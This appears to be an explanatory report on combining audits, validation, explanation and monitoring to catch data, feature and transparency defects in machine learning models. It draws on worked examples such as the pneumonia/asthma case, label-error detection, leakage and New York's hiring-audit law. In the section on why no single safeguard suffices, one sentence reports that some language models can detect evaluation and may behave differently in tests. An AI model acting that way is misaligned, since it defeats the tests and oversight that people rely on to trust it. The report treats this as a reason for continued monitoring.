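# Combining partial safeguards for machine learning risks: audits, validation, explanation and post-deployment monitoring

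## Three kinds of problem and four partial safeguards

A machine learning model is a computer program whose behaviour comes from examples rather than from rules written by a programmer. Hospitals use such models to estimate which patients are likely to get worse, banks use them to score loan applicants, and chatbots run on a kind called language models. A model can fail because its examples were bad, because it relies on the wrong signals in them, or because nobody responsible for it can see how it works. Organisations try to catch these failures with four safeguards: audits, validation, explanations and monitoring. Each safeguard finds some defects and misses others. A defect here means any property of a model, its data or its use that can cause harm if nobody finds and fixes it.

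### From examples to use

Developers usually start from a table of past cases. Each row holds facts about one case, called features, and the answer the model should learn to give, called the label. Google's introductory page *Supervised Learning* describes the model as a collection of numbers that relates patterns in the features to values of the label. To train a neural network, for example, a program makes a prediction for a case, compares it with the label, and changes the numbers slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this across the cases until further changes stop helping.

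*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) uses the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients, of whom 1,542 (10.86%) died. Each record has 46 features, including age, heart rate, blood tests and chest X-ray findings, and a label for whether the patient died. The researchers trained their models on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352.

A model can do well on its training cases by memorising them, so developers hold back other cases to test it on. Google's *Datasets* gives this standard advice. But the held-back patients usually come from the same hospitals and years as the rest, so the test mostly shows how the model does on similar patients. *From Algorithm to Bedside* (2026), a guide for clinicians, reports that such testing almost always overstates performance in real use.

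When the model is in use, it takes a new patient's features before anyone knows the label and returns a score. Someone has to choose a decision threshold, the score at which staff act. In the pneumonia project, the plan was to admit high-risk patients and treat low-risk ones at home. Once staff act on the scores, the model influences which care patients get, and therefore the outcomes in future records.

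### Data, feature and transparency problems

A data problem is a defect in the training data, such as wrong labels, missing groups or leaked answers (features that reveal the label but will not be available when the model makes predictions). For example, if people mark newsletters as spam only because they are tired of them, a filter trained on those labels will hide newsletters from readers who want them.

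A feature problem occurs when a model relies on an input signal that predicts the label in the data but not for the right reason. Researchers call such a signal a shortcut or a spurious correlation. If most of the cats in a photo collection are lying on sofas, a model can sort the collection quite well by detecting sofas, but it will then label a photo of an empty sofa as a cat.

A transparency problem arises when the people responsible for a model cannot see how it works, what went into it or how well it performs. For example, a shopkeeper who rents a fraud detector may be unable to find out why it rejected a regular customer's card, or how often this happens. The cause may be the mathematics, but it may equally be a contract. US bank regulators warn in the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) that a vendor might not hand over the code, data or methodology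 behind its product.

One defect can be all three kinds of problem at once, and the best-known case comes from the pneumonia records. In the mid-1990s a project compared several learning methods on such records. One method produced readable rules, including one that patients with asthma have a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. This was true in the data because hospitals usually sent asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Doctors following a model built on this pattern might have treated asthma patients at home, without the intensive care that had lowered their risk.

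The case involved a data problem because the label recorded whether patients died after treatment, while the decision required their risk of death without it. It also involved a feature problem because the models treated asthma as protective. The neural networks, the most accurate models in the project, added a transparency problem. The researchers were certain that these networks had learned the same pattern, but nobody could see it in their weights.

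The team knew how to repair the asthma error, for example by retraining without that feature, but they rejected the neural networks because they could not tell what else needed repair. For instance, pregnant women might also have received especially aggressive care, and the networks might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk. The team instead chose logistic regression, an older method that gives each feature a single weight. It had learned the asthma pattern too, but a person could see the weight and change it. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a model on the records that was more accurate and still readable, and it again associated asthma with lower risk. It did the same for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, and the researchers suspected the same cause.

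### Measuring errors

An invented example illustrates the basic measures. A model assesses 1,000 pneumonia patients, 100 of whom will die. At the chosen threshold, it flags 170 patients: 80 of those who will die and 90 of the 900 who will live.

- The miss rate is 20 out of 100, or 20%. Medical papers more often report the complement, sensitivity, which is 80%.
- The false alarm rate is 90 out of 900, or 10%.
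- The positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who really are in danger, is 80 out of 170, or 47%.

The positive predictive value depends heavily on how common the outcome is. If only 10 patients in 1,000 die, and the miss rate and false alarm rate stay the same, the model flags 8 patients correctly and 99 wrongly, so the positive predictive value falls to about 7%.

All of these figures change with the threshold. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarises performance over every threshold. It is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose three patients who died had scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and four who survived had 0.7, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. There are twelve ways to pair a patient who died with one who survived. The patient who died has the higher score in nine of these pairs,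 so the AUROC is 9/12, or 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. On one of the 1990s pneumonia datasets, the neural network had an AUROC of 0.86 and logistic regression had 0.77.

Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) point out in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* that the AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If every score is divided by 100, the AUROC stays the same, although even the sickest patient may now fall below the threshold. They also argue that no AUROC value is high enough by itself to make a model useful, since the measure ignores how harmful each kind of error is.

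The same counting applies to safeguards. A safeguard's miss rate is the share of real defects that it fails to flag, and its false alarm rate is the share of sound models or cases that it wrongly flags. Hospitals can count a model's misses because they eventually learn which patients died. But nobody has a complete list of a model's defects, so the miss rate of an audit or an explanation usually stays unknown unless someone plants defects and counts how many the reviewers find.

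### The four safeguards in outline

Audits come in two forms, one for the data and one for the whole system, so they take up two rows of the table.

| Safeguard | Takes in | Puts out | When | Who usually runs it | Problems it can reveal in principle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit of the data | The dataset, its origin, labels, make-up and splits | Errors, gaps and leaks | Before training, and when the data change | Data owners, data scientists, reviewers with access | Data problems; signals that could become shortcuts |
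| Audit of the system | Documents, test results, logs, sometimes the model itself | Findings and demands for change | Before release and at intervals afterwards | Internal auditors, hired outside auditors, regulators | Transparency problems; data and feature problems that the other safeguards left open |
| Validation | The model and labelled cases it did not train on | Error rates, overall and by group | Mostly before release | Developers, then separate validators | Data and feature problems that worsen results on the test cases |
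| Explanation | The model and one or more cases | An account of what drove the outputs | During development, review and use | Data scientists and validators; users read the results | Feature problems; part of the transparency problem |
| Monitoring | Live inputs, outputs and, when they arrive, outcomes | Trends and alerts | Repeatedly after release | The organisation using the model, or its vendor | Data and feature problems that show up in use, including drift |

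Drift is a change over time in the inputs, or in the relation between inputs and outcomes. In practice, the rows overlap. The bank regulators treat monitoring as part of validation, and *Operationalizing fair AI in healthcare* (Rebocho, Marques and colleagues, 2026) defines auditing broadly enough to include accuracy checks. Engineers also use "validation" in a narrower sense, calling the data on which they tune a model a validation set.

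The safeguards people can run depend on their access to the system, as *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) describes for audits. A company's own teams can inspect the training data and the model's internals. Hired auditors typically get documents and tests under controlled conditions, while outside researchers and ordinary users can only try inputs and look at outputs. No group sees every problem, because insiders have the most detailed technical view but users run into failures that never occurred in a test.

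### Why no single safeguard is enough

More skill or money would improve any of these checks, but part of the difficulty would remain. A data audit inspects the dataset, validation measures behaviour on test cases, an explanation describes how outputs depend on inputs, and monitoring tracks behaviour in live use. However carefully people carry out any one of these checks, a defect may not be visible in what that check examines.

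The asthma defect would have been hard to spot in a data audit. An auditor who counted values in the pneumonia records would have noticed that 91% of patients have a recorded heart rate of 0, the code for "normal" or "not measured", and that no patient has a value between 40 and 120. The same check on the asthma column would have found nothing odd, since the asthma diagnoses and the recorded deaths could all be correct. An auditor would have had reason to suspect a problem only after asking how treatment had affected the outcomes.

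Validation would have made the defect look like an improvement. The held-back patients with asthma had received the same intensive care as those in the training set, so a model that counted asthma as protective predicted their deaths more accurately. Caruana recalled in an AAAS conference abstract, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, that the neural network the team decided not to use on patients had been accurate on test data.

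An explanation can reveal this defect if it is faithful to the model and the reader knows enough medicine to recognize the problem. Explanations are much less useful for revealing gaps in the data. For example, the pneumonia dataset contains only adults, but a graph of how risk changes with age would look sensible to someone about to use the model on children.

Monitoring might have exposed the asthma error, but only after patients who were sent home had died. It might also have missed the error, because if doctors had ignored the low scores and kept sending asthma patients to intensive care, those patients would have kept surviving and the scores would have looked right. A similar problem arises whenever the label is a proxy for what people care about. *From model failure to system harm* (2026) warns that a biased proxy can build inequity into a model that does well on the usual metrics.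 Staff who monitor the model against that same label will not see the problem.

Other defects arise or become visible only after release. Palama, Kadiri and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing and Monitoring Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare*, list five sources of bias, two of which arise in use: worse performance in real clinical settings, and clinicians trusting the outputs too much or too little. Language models give a further reason to keep measuring after release. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, note that the same input can produce different outputs, and that some models can detect when they are being evaluated, which raises the suspicion that they behave differently in tests.

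Developers of general-purpose AI combine several safeguards, an approach they call "defence-in-depth", according to the International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025). How much this helps depends on whether the safeguards miss different things. In the asthma example, an ordinary data audit and an ordinary held-out test would both have missed the problem because the treatment had shaped every record in the dataset, including those set aside for testing.

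### *Beyond Explainability* and the three lines of defence

*Beyond Explainability* (Burt, Shirrell and colleagues, 2018) was an early argument for combining explanation with other safeguards. The Future of Privacy Forum, a US nonprofit, published the paper with Immuta, a data-management company, and called it the first framework of its kind (Future of Privacy Forum, 2018). The paper assumes that many of the most powerful models are hard to explain fully and that organisations will use them anyway. It therefore recommends that they record why they accepted a less explainable model and manage the remaining risk by other means.

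Those means are three "lines of defence", each a group of people:

1. Data owners and data scientists build and test the model, and write down its aims and assumptions.
2. Other data scientists, acting as validators, review the data, methods and documents together with legal staff.
3. Reviewers return to the model's assumptions periodically, at least every six months.

Burt and colleagues give detailed advice on all three kinds of problem. They recommend checking data for completeness, accuracy, origin and omitted groups. They suggest altering sensitive inputs to see whether the output changes, and searching for features, such as zip codes, that can stand in for race. After release, staff should compare live data with the training data and send alerts to people who can act on them. Staff in every line of defence should know how to take the model out of service. They also say that an organisation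 can never certify a model as free from risk.

This advice comes from practice, largely in banking, and the paper has no figures on how many defects the three lines catch. The lines also separate the work by team, while the four safeguards differ in the evidence they use. A second team that reran the first team's test on the same held-back patients would bring a fresh judgement, but it would not have found the asthma rule any more easily.

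The lines were inspired by model-risk frameworks such as SR 11-7, a 2011 Federal Reserve letter that US regulators replaced in April 2026. The new guidance keeps a similar division of work. Validation generally comes before first use and monitoring continues afterwards, while internal audit judges whether the other work is rigorous without repeating it. Banks face no supervisory criticism merely for departing from the guidance, which does not cover generative AI. The regulators add that material risk can remain even after rigorous validation.

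## Audits of the data and of the whole system

A data audit can begin before anyone trains a model. The auditor asks where the records came from, whether any appear twice, which groups are missing, whether the labels are correct, whether the test set is separate from the training set, and whether the label measures what people care about. A script can answer some of these questions in minutes, but answering the last one often requires data that the developer never collected.

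### Origin, duplicates and missing groups

To establish a dataset's origin, an auditor finds out who collected the records, when and why, who labeled them, and which were removed. This is much easier if the developers recorded these details at the time. Princeton University's *REFORMS*, a checklist that 19 researchers from several disciplines agreed on, sets out what scientists in any field should report about a machine learning study.

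Exact duplicates are easy to find, but people rarely look for them. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, examined ten of the most commonly used machine learning datasets and found duplicate images in one, Caltech-256, that they had not seen mentioned before. ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photos, has two classes named "maillot" and two named "crane".

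To look for missing groups, the auditor counts the records in each group and compares each group's share with its share of the population the model will be used on. The number of outcomes in each group also matters. If a group makes up 2% of 5,000 patients and one in ten of them dies, the model has only ten deaths from which to learn that group's risk. A group can also be large enough but badly measured. Palama and colleagues call this measurement bias, and suggest comparing error rates across groups and checking the sensors.

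Under EU law, makers of medical AI are expected to check whether their data represent the target population, and an outside body must assess their products. But there is little research on checking representativeness. Of the 66 documents on fair health AI that Rebocho and colleagues reviewed, 23 dealt with fairness measures and only 8 with how representative the data were.

### Finding wrong labels

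Checking every label by hand is too expensive for a large dataset. Confident learning is a method for choosing which labels to check. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, combined several older ideas into a procedure that works with almost any model that outputs probabilities:

1. Split the dataset into parts. Train a model on all but one part and record its predicted probabilities for the part left out. Repeat until every example has a prediction from a model that did not train on it.
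2. Set a threshold for each class. The threshold for class j is the average probability of j among the examples that carry the label j: t_j = (1/n_j) Σ p_j(x), where n_j is the number of these examples and p_j(x) is the predicted probability of j for example x.
3. For each example, find the classes whose probability reaches their threshold. If there are several, take the most probable. If that class differs from the label, count the example as a suspected error.
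4. Scale the counts up so that they match the number of examples with each label. This gives an estimate of how many labels are wrong.
5. Rank the examples by the probability of the given label minus the probability of the likeliest other class. Flag that many examples, starting from the lowest.

Suppose 200 of 1,000 chest X-rays are labelled "pneumonia" and 800 are labelled "healthy". The model's average predicted probability of pneumonia is 0.7 for the first group, and its average predicted probability of "healthy" is 0.9 for the second. These averages are the thresholds for suspecting a label error. An X-ray labelled healthy with a pneumonia probability of 0.75 is a suspected error because 0.75 is above 0.7. An X-ray labelled pneumonia with a 0.8 probability of being healthy is not, even though "healthy" is the more probable class, because 0.8 is below 0.9. Using a separate threshold for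 each class corrects for a model that is overconfident about one of them.

Suppose that 160 of the pneumonia labels and 640 of the healthy ones reach some threshold, and that 10 and 30 of these, respectively, are suspect. Scaling up to all 200 pneumonia labels and 800 healthy labels gives 12.5 and 37.5, or an estimated 50 wrong labels in total. The method flags the 50 lowest-ranked X-rays for a person to look at.

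The method assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class. It allows for people being more likely to mislabel a leopard as a jaguar than as a bathtub. But it assumes they are equally likely to make that mistake with a sharp photo and a blurred one, which is often false.

For their study of test sets, Northcutt and colleagues ran confident learning on each of ten datasets and showed each flagged example to five paid online workers. They counted a label as wrong if fewer than three of the five agreed with it. For the largest datasets, they checked only a random sample of the flagged examples. The table gives six of the ten datasets.

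| Dataset | Contents | Flagged examples checked | Confirmed wrong | Estimated share of wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 100 | 15 | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | Small photos | 275 | 54 | 0.54% |
| AudioSet | Sound clips | 307 | 275 | 1.35% |
| IMDB | Film reviews | 1,310 | 725 | 2.90% |
| ImageNet | Photos | 5,440 | 2,916 | 5.83% |
| QuickDraw | Sketches | 2,500 | 1,870 | 10.12% |

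Across all ten datasets, at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average, and the workers confirmed 51% of the flags. Many false alarms were unusual pictures with correct labels, such as a close-up of part of an old sewing machine or an aeroplane seen from inside its cockpit. On CIFAR-10, four in five flags were false alarms. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) likewise reports that the errors it finds in CIFAR-10 poorly match those people recognise.

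The researchers also checked what the method had missed, which is unusual. Experts found errors in 41% of 934 flagged ImageNet photos and 16% of 1,000 unflagged ones. Since the method had left 89% of the photos unflagged, most of the errors were among those, and the researchers raised their estimate of ImageNet's error rate from 6% to nearly 20%. These figures imply that the method missed about 76% of the errors and flagged about 8% of the correct labels. The share missed depends on what counts as an error, because in more than half of the errors in unflagged photos, a second label was also right. If only photos with one clearly better label count, the method still missed about 60%. Flagged photos were 2.6 times as likely to have errors as unflagged ones, so the method is a good way to decide which labels to check on a limited budget, but a short list of flags is poor evidence that the remaining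 labels are right.

Wrong labels in a test set can lead people to choose the wrong model. Correcting the labels in ImageNet's test set hardly changed the overall ranking of 34 published models, because only 2.9% of the labels were correctable errors by this count. But on just the photos whose labels were corrected, the large network NASNet fell from first place to 29th, and the small network ResNet-18 rose from last to first. The large network had learned the annotators' mistakes along with the objects. Many companies have noisier data than ImageNet. If correctable errors made up about 9% of ImageNet's test set, ResNet-18 would beat the larger ResNet-50, but a developer using the original labels would still pick ResNet-50.

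### Leakage between training and test sets

Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, use "leakage" for any false relationship between features and label that comes from the way researchers collected, sampled or prepared the data. Leaked answers are one form of it. They distinguish eight types:

| Type of leak | How it happens |
|---|---|
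| No test set | Researchers test the model on the cases it trained on. |
| Joint preparation | They fill in missing values, or add copies of rare cases, before splitting the data. |
| Joint feature selection | They choose the features that predict best in the whole dataset, test cases included. |
| Duplicates | The same case is in both sets. |
| Illegitimate features | A feature gives the answer away, such as blood-pressure drugs in a model that predicts high blood pressure. |
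| Time | Some test cases are older than the training cases, so the model has learned from their future. |
| Dependence | Both sets contain tissue images from the same patients, although the claim is about new patients. |
| Biased test sample | Researchers leave out borderline cases of autism, which are the hardest to diagnose. |

An auditor with the data and the code can find several of these mechanically, by searching for patient numbers that appear in both sets, comparing dates, and reading the code to see whether the data were split before or after preparation. Recognizing an illegitimate feature takes someone who knows the subject, because legitimacy depends on what the model predicts. Blood-pressure drugs, for example, would be a legitimate feature in a model that predicts strokes.

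Kapoor and Narayanan collected 22 papers in which researchers from 17 scientific fields looked for errors in their own field's use of machine learning. All 22 reported leakage, which affected 294 papers in total. By May 2024, the running list on Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* page had grown to 41 papers from 30 fields, with 648 affected papers. Such problems affected 156 of 171 papers in one review of legal research and 18 of 122 in one review of brain imaging. The totals are a lower bound because most reviewers read only the papers, not the code. But they cannot show how common leakage is in science generally, since people tend to review fields where they already suspect trouble.

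Kapoor and Narayanan also reran four studies in which complex models had seemed far better than logistic regression at predicting civil wars. In one, the researchers had filled in missing values for the training and test data together. Two others reused a dataset with the same flaw, and the fourth used features that stood in for the outcome. Once Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models did no better than logistic regression in any of them. All four studies had appeared in leading political science journals, and nobody could have found the leaks by reading the papers.

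An auditor can sometimes confirm a suspected leak by reintroducing it. *Critical analysis on the reproducibility of visual quality assessment using deep features* describes an attempt to reproduce the results of five publications on rating the quality of images and video. The new results were far worse than the published ones. When the researchers added the leaks they suspected, they reproduced the published scores for four of the five.

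Kapoor and Narayanan propose a "model info sheet" to prevent leaks. Researchers answer its 21 questions to argue that their model is free of each type of leak. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that researchers can still make false claims, and that nobody can verify the answers without the code and data. But filling in the sheet forces developers to think about each type of leak, which may be most of its value, since the errors the two found look like honest mistakes.

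### When the label measures the wrong thing

The labels in a dataset can all be accurate and still measure the wrong thing. The standard example is an algorithm that US health systems used to select patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. By industry estimates, such tools assess about 200 million people in the United States each year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score.

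The study used the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. Patients above the 97th percentile of the risk score were automatically eligible for the programme. At that percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

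The developers had left race out of the features, but the cause was the label. The programme was for people with complex health needs, while the label was the patient's medical costs in the following year. Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so a model that predicts costs accurately will underestimate how ill Black patients are, even though sicker people usually cost more. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that barriers to care, discrimination and distrust of doctors all contribute to the gap in costs.

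An auditor who compared the scores with the label would have found almost nothing wrong. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, later costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. The defect appeared only when the researchers compared the scores with other measures of health, such as diagnoses and laboratory results.

The defect was large. The researchers simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the Black and White patients at the threshold were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the automatically eligible group from 17.7% to 46.5%. They also trained three new models in the same way on different labels. The highest-risk group was 14.1% Black when the label was total cost and 26.7% Black when it was the number of active chronic conditions. Training on chronic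 conditions made the model worse at finding high-cost patients, a modest drawback if the aim is to help sick people. The top 3% of patients accounted for 16.5% of all costs under the total-cost model and 12.1% under the chronic-conditions model.

Doctors made the final decisions on enrolment but corrected very little of this. Of the patients they enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% if they had picked at random among patients with similar scores.

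A 2025 method called AEquity might let an auditor find such a label with much less data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* reports a test on this same problem with 1,024 patients, 3% of those available. The researchers calculated a measure by race for each of three possible labels, and report that it identified the least biased one. This is encouraging, but they already knew which label that was, and somebody had already thought of the alternatives and collected them, which is the hard part in most audits.

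### What a data audit cannot reveal

Nobody can tell from a dataset alone which of its signals a model will use. Networks trained on the same ImageNet photos picked up the annotators' mistakes to very different degrees. Kapoor and Narayanan mention models that learned to detect pneumonia from one hospital's X-rays but did badly at another hospital because of subtle differences in how the two produced their images. An auditor could have warned that every image came from one hospital, but listing the differences a network might exploit would have been close to impossible.

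The data also may not show how they were produced. *The long road to fairer algorithms* (Kusner and Loftus, 2020) gives the example of work visa decisions. If officials treat people differently by country, and religion also varies by country, the records can look the same whether or not religion affected the decisions. An auditor needs an experiment or outside knowledge to tell whether it did. The asthma patients in the pneumonia records posed the same difficulty.

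A data audit covers only data collected before the audit. After the model's release, a hospital may buy a new scanner, change how it codes diagnoses or take over a clinic with different patients. The auditor's findings will still be true of the old data but will be less relevant to the data the model now receives.

### System audits and the auditor's access

In a system audit, internal auditors usually have better access than external ones, but they report to the people whose work they criticise. External auditors are freer to give bad news but depend on what the organisation agrees to show them.

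| Access | What the auditor can do | What this can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Submit test cases, such as pairs of CVs that differ in one detail | That the system treats some groups or cases differently | Why it does so |
| Documents | Compare the stated aims, tests and limits with each other and with the rules | Which checks the developer reports, and which are missing | Whether the reports are true |
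| Data and code | Rerun the analysis, search for leaks, compare the label with other measures | Data problems and errors in reported results | Which signals the model uses |
| Model internals | Trace how inputs affect the score inside the model | Feature problems, if the model is readable enough | How people act on the scores |

An auditor who sees only a system's outputs can still run an experiment. Kusner and Loftus suggest sending an online health service two patient profiles that differ only in a name associated with one ethnic group. If the recommendations differ, the name caused the difference. Kusner and Loftus warn that such tests can underestimate discrimination, because few aspects of ethnicity are as easy to change as a name.

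Documents alone are weak evidence. The journal reviewers of the civil war papers had full written accounts of the methods and still missed every leak.

The health-cost case supports giving auditors access to data. Obermeyer and colleagues write that outsiders can document a disparity but can usually only guess at its cause. They had the algorithm's inputs and outputs, knew what it predicted, and could link its scores to each patient's later health. With this access, they identified the cause and tested a remedy without interpreting the model's inner workings. A second measure of the outcome is more useful than the model's weights for investigating a defect in the label, though the weights may be more useful for investigating a shortcut.

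An external auditor can also bring secret test cases. Kapoor and Narayanan observe that leakage is less of a problem in modelling competitions, because an impartial organiser holds the test set and no participant sees it. In most research, the same person builds the model and has all the data. An auditor with fresh cases separates these two roles, as the organiser does in a competition.

### The records an audit needs

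An auditor who arrives a year after release can only study decisions that somebody recorded. To check a hiring tool's treatment of applicants, for example, the auditor needs each applicant's data as the tool received it, the version of the model, the score, the threshold at the time and what the employer did next. The auditor also needs each applicant's demographic group, which employers may not have collected, and a later measure of who was suitable.

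Developers seldom keep records with audits in mind. Foalem, Da Silva and colleagues (2025) studied 85 open-source GitHub projects in *Logging Requirement for Continuous Auditing of Responsible Machine Learning-based Applications*. They chose projects that showed some concern for responsible AI, so these were probably better than average. Of 5,733 calls to libraries for privacy, fairness, explanation and security, 89.3% concerned privacy and 2.1% fairness. The projects recorded how well their models performed, but not fairness measures or the results of explanation methods. An auditor would have to calculate those afterwards, if the underlying data still existed.

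*Pramana* (2026), a proposal for recording the evidence behind each automated claim, points out that the auditor of an opaque hiring tool has to reconstruct every candidate's score from logs. Under the proposed system, the tool would produce an auditable record for each candidate as it worked. This would make the auditor's work easier, but a complete record of the tool's claims about a candidate would not guarantee that those claims were relevant to the job.

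### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144 requires audits of automated tools that employers use to select people for jobs or promotion. The city council passed it in 2021, and the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing it on 5 July 2023. Employers must have an independent auditor examine the tool for bias every year, publish a summary of the audit, and tell candidates about the tool ten business days before using it. *Pramana* describes the bias test as a comparison of selection rates between groups.

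Suppose a tool recommends 200 of 1,000 men and 170 of 1,000 women for interview. The selection rates are 20% and 17%, so the women's impact ratio is 17/20, or 0.85. Under a US rule of thumb that Kusner and Loftus describe, no group's rate should be below 80% of the highest group's rate, so this tool would be acceptable. But the ratio doesn't account for whether the candidates could do the job, so it would be the same if the tool had chosen the most qualified women or the least qualified.

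The required audit also leaves out a lot. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers responded to the law, calls it the first in the world to require published bias audits of commercial algorithms, but prefers the term "disparate impact audit" because the test measures one kind of bias and covers only race and gender. A tool that rejected everyone over 55 could still have a perfect ratio for both. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) adds that the city's rules let the auditor decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it, so two auditors could both follow the law and do very different amounts of work.

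*Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a count of only nineteen published audits in the first six months. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them, so an outsider who finds no audit on a company's website cannot tell whether the company is breaking the law, has decided the law does not apply, or uses no such tool. This makes the low count hard to interpret and the law hard to enforce.

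The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 cases of potential non-compliance, where the city had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The department struggled most when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit, according to a summary of the findings on the local news site 100 Percent Bronx (2025). Enforcement most needs to reach these employers. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the city promised improvements. By November 2026 the department had a new commissioner and more money and staff, and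 WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) told companies to expect more aggressive enforcement in general.

### Independent audits and false assurance

Other laws leave similar gaps. Since 2024 the EU's Digital Services Act has required yearly independent audits of online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million users. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) notes that the EU's AI Act relies mostly on companies to check themselves. The paper also points out that auditors do not always have to publish their reports, which makes it hard to learn from them or agree on standards.

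Critics worry that narrow audits are worse than no audit. An employer can announce that its tool has passed an independent bias audit, and a job applicant will reasonably take this to mean that the tool is fair. An auditor who tested only whether the health-cost algorithm predicted costs equally well for Black and White patients would have approved it, and that approval would have made the algorithm harder to challenge.

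The same example is part of the case for independent audits. The algorithm was in wide use, and its developers and the hospitals could have compared its scores with patients' health at any time. Outside researchers did so because they were interested in a different question. Likewise, the Comptroller's staff looked at the same kind of evidence as the city and found many more apparent violations. Even a narrow audit makes some new facts public, and Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, used published New York audits to suggest how other cities and states could write better laws. They work for a firm that sells auditing software, so they have an interest in more such laws being passed.

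We have no good evidence yet on whether New York's audits have made hiring fairer or merely reassured people. Testing this would require data on which applicants the tools wrongly rejected, and the law does not oblige employers to collect it. The danger of false assurance depends a great deal on how the findings are worded. "The tool passed its bias audit" can lead people to believe that the auditor checked much more than they did. It is more useful to state what the audit covered and what it left out, as in "The tool recommended men and women at similar rates last year; we did not examine age, disability or whether it chose suitable people."

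## Validation before release

A data audit cannot show which signals a model will rely on. Validation comes closer to showing this by running the model on labelled cases it has not seen and counting the errors. How useful the count is depends on where those cases came from. The table lists five forms of validation, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Form | Test cases | What a good result largely rules out | What can still be wrong |
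|---|---|---|---|
| Random hold-out | A random share of the records used for development | Memorised training cases | Any shortcut or wrong label that runs through all the records |
| Later period | Records from the same place, but newer than the training cases | Patterns that had already faded by then | Anything peculiar to that place |
| External site | Records from a place that played no part in development | Reliance on one site's scanners, coding habits or mix of patients | Shortcuts that both sites share; features that arrive too late to use |
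| Silent running | Live cases, with the predictions hidden from staff | Faulty data feeds; unrealistic test cases | How staff will respond; defects that normal care conceals |
| Prospective trial | Live cases, with staff using the model for some of them | A model that is accurate but does not improve care | Rare harms; other places; later changes |

Few medical models get beyond the top of this table. *Translating machine learning innovations into clinical practice* (Deng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) cites a sample of 10,462 algorithms, of which fewer than 1% had been externally validated. It also cites a 2024 review that found only 86 randomised trials of such systems, mostly in single centres and focused on diagnostic performance rather than benefit to patients. Regulators have not required stronger evidence. Most AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration has cleared rely on retrospective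 studies at a single site, according to *From Algorithm to Bedside*.

### Why a shortcut survives a random hold-out

A random split gives the test set the same correlations as the training set. A shortcut that predicts the label in the training data therefore also predicts it in the test data, so a model that uses the shortcut gets a better test score.

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, showed this with chest X-rays from two hospital systems. At Mount Sinai in New York, 34.2% of the X-rays had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), a US government research centre. The researchers trained a neural network on both collections, with no patient in both the training and the test set. The network had an AUROC of 0.931 on held-out X-rays from the two systems together,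 but 0.815 on X-rays from a third system, in Indiana.

The network's scores for each hospital, 0.805 on Mount Sinai's X-rays and 0.733 on the NIH's, were a warning sign. It scored higher on the mixture than on either part because the mixture contains many pairs in which the patient with pneumonia is from Mount Sinai and the patient without it is from the NIH. A model can rank such a pair correctly by recognising the hospital.

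The AUROC from this trick can be calculated. Let a be the share of pneumonia X-rays that come from Mount Sinai, and b the share of all other X-rays that do. If a model gives every Mount Sinai image the same high score and every NIH image the same low one, its AUROC is 1/2 + (a − b)/2, counting ties as half. In the full collection, a is about 91% and b about 20%, which gives 0.86. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 on their test set when they ranked X-rays by hospital alone.

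The researchers trained a network to identify which hospital an image came from, and it was correct for 99.95% of the NIH test images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai's. It used a metal marker that technicians place in the corner of the image to show left and right. But covering the marker would not have solved the problem, because in a sample of 100 NIH images, nearly three quarters of the regions in an average image were each enough to identify the hospital with near certainty.

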